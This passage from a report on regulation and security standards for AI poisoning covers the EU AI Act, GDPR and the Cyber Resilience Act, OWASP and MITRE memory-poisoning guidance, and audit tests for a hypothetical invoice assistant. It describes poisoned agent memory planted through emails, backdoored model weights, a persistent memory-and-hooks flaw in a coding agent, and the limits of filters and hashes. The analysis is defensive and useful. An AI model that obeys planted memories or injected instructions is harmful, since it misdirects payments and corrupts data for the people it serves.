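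Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Routine saving to an agent's memory within the documented limits therefore needs no new assessment if the memory qualifies as learning. Otherwise, the provider can still argue that it foresaw the saving in the original assessment.

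Schnurr suggests asking whether new functions create new or greater risks, and cites draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, on whether an update enables new attack scenarios. Adding persistent memory to an agent that was assessed without it does enable them, because one email can then influence later sessions. Replacing the model with a newer version is harder to classify, and the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

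It makes more sense to treat a planted memory as a security failure that the existing provider must correct, although it could also fit the definition literally, since nobody foresaw the entry and it may break the security requirements. Under that literal reading, the attacker would be a third party who had modified the system, and so its new provider, which is absurd. If the same attack keeps working, the fault lies in the original design or assessment.

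Schnurr notes that providers have an incentive to describe the permitted changes broadly, because doing so postpones new assessments. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of self-changing agents in credit decisions, instead limits an agent's changes to a fixed set of parameters in the surrounding software and checks each change before admitting it. A provider could similarly document which kinds of memory an agent may save and forbid all others. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

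### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it, with some exemptions for open-source models. These records could help investigators trace poisoned data, but these duties don't require developers to find it.

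Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which generally include those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, including against attackers. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and adequately protect the model's cybersecurity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends that protection across the model's lifecycle where appropriate and lists data sets among the things a developer can secure.

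The cybersecurity duty clearly covers attacks in which someone breaks into a developer's storage and alters a data set. The duty to assess systemic risks, including those arising from a model's development, better fits attacks in which someone posts text on a public website and waits for a crawler to collect it, since this breaches nobody's security. That duty concerns harms with a significant impact on the EU market, so it might cover a backdoor that could divert payments at thousands of companies, but probably not one that affects ten invoices.

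The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. Its safety and security chapter lists filtering training data among possible safeguards and requires signatories to protect model weights. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that the model was involved. The Code uses "harmful manipulation" to mean the manipulation of people, so its provisions on that risk don't address poisoned models.

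Commitment 8 covers responsibility inside the developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A developer could use these roles to make someone responsible for the origin of training data, which the research and security teams might otherwise leave to each other. But the 2026 amending regulation states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

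The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand access to frontier models, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

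### Memories about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the strongest EU law already in force on poisoned memory, provided the memory concerns an identifiable person. It applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Personal data includes a sole trader's bank details and the name of a large company's accounts clerk, but normally not the company's account number.

The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, must keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. People can demand that the controller correct their data, or in some circumstances erase it, and normally have a right to an answer within a month. The controller must also pass corrections on to anyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

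These duties apply to the data wherever it is stored. If a clerk deletes the false record but leaves the summary and the payment procedure built from it, the company still holds inaccurate data about the supplier. A person who disputes an entry can also require the company to restrict use of that entry while checking it, which amounts to quarantine in an agent's memory.

A false memory may also be a personal data breach under the GDPR, whose definition includes unlawful alteration of data following a breach of security. A planted entry that mixes up patients' records, as in the hospital experiment by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, would threaten accuracy and confidentiality. A controller must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed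 extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but the existing rule applies unless lawmakers adopt the change. It is less certain that an email the agent itself saved involves a "breach of security".

Correcting the weights is much harder. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a trained model may itself contain personal data, depending on the case. If it does, a developer could receive a correction request that no simple edit can satisfy.

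### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and devices sold in the EU. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

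The manufacturer needs reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. Manifold Security's demonstration of forged clicks in Claude's browser extension would not meet that test by itself, though a criminal's use of the same flaw would. An agent's general tendency to obey injected text is harder to classify. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include it, but reporting every successful injection as an exploited vulnerability would produce a flood of notices about a well-known weakness.

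A service that runs entirely on its supplier's servers usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, unless it is a necessary remote part of a covered product from the same manufacturer. An agent installed on a company's computers may therefore be covered when a hosted one isn't. The 2026 amendments also confirm that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

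### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal statute on poisoned training data or agent memory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or theft.

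A company that unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages changes the weights itself, so the word "unauthorised" probably doesn't cover this. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, but tampering with weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so tampering that only diverted a payment wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and a 72-hour reporting deadline, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

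A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the framework works like licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Testing before release could at best find a backdoor in the model, because the agent saves its memories later.

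*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports that US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, that the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and that a request for information is to follow.

China regulates training data more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers that serve the public to use data and base models from lawful sources and to take effective measures to improve the quality of the data, including its truthfulness and accuracy. Providers must also check samples of human labelling. These duties apply whether or not a service is high-risk, but they concern data quality and lawful content more than attacks. A December 2025 draft of rules for services that imitate human companions expressly required providers to guard against data poisoning and tampering. Neither text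 would normally cover an assistant that a company uses only internally.

### Three firms and one poisoned assistant

Suppose an EU wholesaler builds an invoice assistant for its own use. It licenses a model with systemic risk from one firm and rents a hosted memory service from another. Under the AI Act, the wholesaler is both provider and deployer of the assistant because it put the system into service for itself, while the memory firm is neither provider nor deployer. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the division between provider and deployer breaks down in agents assembled from several parts, and this example shows part of the problem.

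If an attacker's email plants a false account number for a supplier who is a sole trader, the wholesaler is the controller under the GDPR and must correct the number everywhere. The memory firm is probably its processor, handling the data on the wholesaler's instructions. It must keep the store secure, help with corrections and tell the wholesaler about a breach without undue delay. If the supplier is instead a large company and the entry names no one, the GDPR does not require either firm to correct the number.

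If the false number comes from a backdoor in the weights, the model developer has duties under Article 55, while the wholesaler can do little except stop using the model. The rule requiring written agreements with suppliers applies only to high-risk systems, so the wholesaler would have to negotiate access to records, notice of attacks and help with repairs with both the developer and the memory firm. Notice matters because, as in Schnurr's hospital example, a routine update to one system can alter the results of unchanged systems that rely on it. Likewise, a change to the memory firm's search could bring an old false entry back into use.

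The wholesaler couldn't recover the stolen payment under these rules either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers defective software but compensates only individuals. So the wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts, its bank or its insurer.

| Layer | Duty | Responsible party | Legal status in December 2026 | Effect in the wholesaler's case |
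|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Document data provenance and filtering (AI Act, Article 53) | Developer of a general-purpose model | Binding and enforceable | Applies to the model developer |
| Training | Assess systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Binding and enforceable | Applies to the model developer |
| Training | Follow the Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary | Applies if the developer has signed |
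| Training | Meet data quality rules (Article 10) | Provider of a high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None unless the assistant's use becomes high-risk |
| Training | Publish safeguards for weights, report critical incidents | Large frontier developers | Binding in California; from January 2027 in New York | Applies if the developer is covered, but a stolen payment isn't reportable |
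| Training | Use lawful sources and improve data quality | Providers of public generative AI services in China | Binding | None |
| Memory | Keep personal data accurate, correct or erase them | Controller, with the processor's help | Binding (GDPR) | Applies to the wholesaler, with help from the memory firm, if the entry concerns a person |
| Memory | Secure personal data and report breaches | Controller and processor | Binding (GDPR) | Applies to both; the memory firm reports to the wholesaler |
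| Input and memory | Resist hostile inputs and feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider of a high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; coverage of memory unsettled | None unless the assistant's use becomes high-risk |
| Any layer | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer of a covered product | Binding since September 2026 | Probably none for the hosted memory service; would apply to the maker of any covered software the wholesaler installs |

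## Security standards and guidance for each layer

Laws such as the AI Act rarely specify which technical measures are enough. Security bodies publish more detailed guidance, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Auditors can use some of these documents as checklists, but others only name attacks or describe good practice.

### Training data and models

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US standards institute NIST published as AI 100-2 in March 2025, gives developers and auditors shared names for attacks and describes known defences and their limits. It sets no requirements, so an organisation can't pass or fail it.

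ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, sets requirements, marked by "shall", and makes recommendations, marked by "should". ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. Some duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and others on operators, who run it. The wholesaler that built the invoice assistant is both a developer and an operator.

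Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's web address, and the date and time of collection. These records are mainly for tracing poisoned data, which ETSI expects developers to discover only after training, if at all. The time matters because a page may contain poisoned content for only a few minutes, as with timed edits to Wikipedia. Recording the date is only recommended, so a developer could leave it out and still meet the requirement.

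Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they supply to others, so that operators can check that a downloaded file is the one the developer released. This check detects later tampering, but a model poisoned before release will still pass it.

*AI Data Security*, which US agencies published in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes to their data, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. It also suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this even if the data contained undiscovered poison.

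Operators who choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. Few developers publish details of their pretraining data, so the wholesaler may well need such a justification. An auditor can check that the document exists, but has to use judgement to decide whether the added controls are adequate.

ETSI also requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. Re-running them would have exposed the backdoored 30B model from Zhan and colleagues, which had lost most of its coding ability, but not the 4B model from Hu and colleagues. The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't specifically require developers and operators to search for triggers.

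### Persistent memory

ETSI's standard has no provision about an agent's memory, and its definition of data poisoning covers only training sets. Its general rules on logging and recovery still apply to systems with memory. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major risks, gives more specific guidance and includes an entry called "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06). OWASP (2025) published the list in December after consulting more than 100 experts.

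The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, covers the same risk. Its technique "AI Agent Context Poisoning" has two forms. An attacker either alters saved memories or plants instructions in a long-running conversation, such as a Slack channel that several people share with an agent. MITRE rates both as "demonstrated", below its top rating of "realized". Microsoft linked its February findings on promotional buttons to the same technique.

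Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the nine guidelines in OWASP's entry. The table compares them with MITRE's "Memory Hardening" controls.

| Subject | OWASP's ASI06 entry | MITRE's Memory Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Write permission | Give the least access necessary, scan new entries before saving them, and don't let the agent's own output automatically become trusted memory | Authenticate each operation, check that it is authorised, and limit the size and frequency of updates |
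| Separation of users | Isolate sessions and subject areas, with a separate namespace for each customer in a shared store | Confine each operation to the right user, customer, agent and session |
| Expiry | Keep sensitive data for less time and expire unverified entries | Define retention and deletion policies |
| Logging | Record sources and detect suspicious updates | Record the source of every update, audit important reads and writes, and watch for repeated updates written by the agent itself |
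| Restoration | Keep snapshots and support rollback and quarantine | Keep a history with known good versions, and quarantine or roll back suspicious records |

MITRE's inclusion of reads is important for agents such as Hermes, whose automatic recall leaves no tool call to log.

Neither list sets a limit on how long an unverified entry may last or how many updates are too many, so developers must decide for themselves. When Velida checked his own health-tracking agent, Biotrackr, he found that it stored each conversation separately and never saved raw tool results. But it didn't scan messages before saving them, delete old conversations or raise alerts about unusual activity. It also shared one cache of tool results across all sessions, and its tests included no attacks on memory.

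Velida suggests reducing the trust in a message as it ages:

trust after d days = original trust × e^(−0.01d)

With his suggested cut-off of 0.5, a message that starts at 1.0 stays in use for 69 days. If the invoice assistant used this rule, a false account number would still score 0.81 after three weeks, when the supplier's next invoice arrives. His suggested 90-day limit for stored conversations would also leave time for about three monthly invoices.

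OWASP's entry also recommends two separate checks before the agent uses a "high-impact" memory, for example a provenance score and a tag showing that a person has verified it. This suits bank details well, because a convincing email couldn't supply the tag. But the quoted guideline doesn't define "high-impact", and developers can weaken it. Velida's sample code accepts any message less than 24 hours old in place of human verification, so newly planted text would pass that check.

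An attacker may also bypass the agent's normal process for saving memories. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco found in the coding agent Claude Code. A developer copied a software project and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. A malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. The payload continued to influence the agent in other projects and after reboots. To close the route Cisco had identified, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, which contains the agent's most trusted instructions.

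If a package changes a memory file directly, a filter on what the agent saves won't detect the change, but comparing the file with a stored hash can reveal it. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), open-source software that screens an agent's memory reads and writes, includes this comparison and is OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06. A hash can't show whether an entry the agent saved normally is true.

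### Current input

The OWASP AI Exchange is a continuously updated guide of more than 300 pages. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, its contributors have supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, and another 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard meant to support the AI Act. For audits, OWASP points to a separate checklist, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, which has three levels of verification.

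OWASP's *General controls* recommends testing a system with prompt injections before deployment. The overview adds that an evaluation describes a system's behaviour but doesn't prove that the system is correct, so it recommends recording the test data, assumed attacker, model version, configuration and operating conditions with each result. These details can change the result considerably, as happened with Claude Opus 5 when Gray Swan's set of attacks grew.

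According to OWASP, a customer using a hosted model still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions. The wholesaler therefore can't rely on the model developer's injection tests, which didn't include the wholesaler's payment tool or invoice approval rules.

MITRE recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data enters the context, and considering user confirmation for every high-consequence action. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI also recommends that organisations regularly audit whether human oversight still works. To audit oversight of the invoice assistant, testers could add some altered account numbers to the clerk's approval queue and count how many the clerk catches.

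NIST is planning more detailed requirements for agents, but they don't exist yet. They will be control overlays, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls tailored from general baselines. The baselines come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents.

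As of the project's October 2026 update, the only overlay text available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST calls a discussion draft. The update also renamed the project, because an executive order of 29 September tells federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In January 2026, NIST separately asked the public for information on securing agents. The request may shape later guidance but sets no requirements.

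### Which requirements an auditor can test

Requirements to keep records or block a specific action are the easiest to audit. A general requirement to withstand attacks, such as ETSI's for AI systems, is much harder to audit.

| Requirement | What an auditor can check | Evidence that it helps | Clear pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record training-data sources | Whether the developer can trace a given web page | Helps after someone reports poison, but doesn't prevent it | Yes, for each page tested |
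| Publish model hashes | Whether the files match | Detects changes after release | Yes |
| Re-run evaluations | Whether the tests took place | Catches damage to general ability, but often misses backdoors | No |
| Scan new memories | Whether every write goes through the scan | Injection filters caught 23% to 68% of the attacks in MPBench | No |
| Separate users' memories | Whether one account can retrieve another's entries | Limits the spread, but doesn't protect the first victim | Yes |
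| Expire unverified memories | Whether old entries disappear on time | Weak; planted entries often survived routine forgetting | Only if the operator sets a period |
| Restore known good memory | Whether staff can do it in a drill | Restored memory exactly after all eight attacks in one study, if the agent couldn't reach the backup | Only if the operator sets one |
| Restrict tools after untrusted input | Whether the software blocks a forbidden call | CaMeL did 77% of AgentDojo tasks with such guarantees in force | Yes, for each rule |
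| Withstand adversarial attacks | Only the tests that the organisation chooses | Attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition | No |

An organisation could satisfy most of these requirements and still have an assistant that pays the wrong account. The wholesaler should therefore prioritise the software restrictions on payments, which don't depend on recognising hostile text. Records and backups become important when an attack gets past those restrictions.

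### Auditing the invoice assistant

The auditor first asks for training-data records. The wholesaler would have to ask the model's developer for the data sources and collection dates. The wholesaler should also have the exact model version, its own evaluation results for that version and a written justification for any missing information. If it fine-tuned the model on its own invoices, it needs the same records for those invoices.

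To test whether a developer can trace poisoned data, an auditor could supply the URL of a page that carried planted text and ask whether the corpus includes it and which model versions trained on it. A document describing the data isn't enough to show this. If the developer refuses to answer, the auditor should record the gap instead of accepting a general assurance that the data are clean.

The second request is for the memory change log, which should show the time of each change, the text before and after, the source, and any older entries the model used. In the earlier example, an investigator should be able to trace the false account number from the attacker's email to the record, the summary and the procedure. The log should also show which entries the assistant recalled before each payment.

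A restoration test then shows whether staff can use the log:

1. In an isolated copy of the system, testers send a false account number for an invented supplier. If the assistant doesn't save it, they insert it directly, because this test measures recovery.
2. The assistant processes ordinary mail until it has built other entries from the false one and saved some genuine changes.
3. Staff receive only a complaint that the supplier hasn't been paid. They use the log to find the false entry and everything built from it.
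4. They restore the memory from a backup the assistant can't reach, then reapply the genuine changes.
5. Testers submit another invoice in a new session and check which account the assistant tries to pay.

The report should give the time taken, the number of false entries left and the number of genuine ones lost. The wholesaler has to set its own time limit, ideally shorter than the gap between payment runs. The repair has failed if any payment in step 5 is wrong.

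The third request is for the results of repeated injection tests. A short series without a success proves little. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because an attack with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 1%, testers need 299 independent attempts without a success. Attempts that reuse a few documents aren't independent, so the tests should cover many scenarios. Testers should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success. If 1,000 attempts across 20 scenarios produce four successes, all in one scenario, the two figures are 0.4% and 5%.

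The tests should continue into later sessions, because some optimised attacks in MemoryDojo rarely worked at first but did more damage later. MITRE recommends repeating security tests whenever the system or its components change, which for this assistant includes a new model, tool or memory system. It also tells testers to remove any persistent instructions they planted, so the audit doesn't leave the assistant's memory poisoned.

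None of these documents sets an acceptable success rate for injections. For payments, the wholesaler can avoid choosing a rate by having its software refuse payments to any account that isn't in the company's register. A single test payment to an unregistered account would then fail the audit, regardless of the average success rate. A tolerated rate makes more sense for failures that staff can easily notice and correct, such as an invoice missing from a daily summary.
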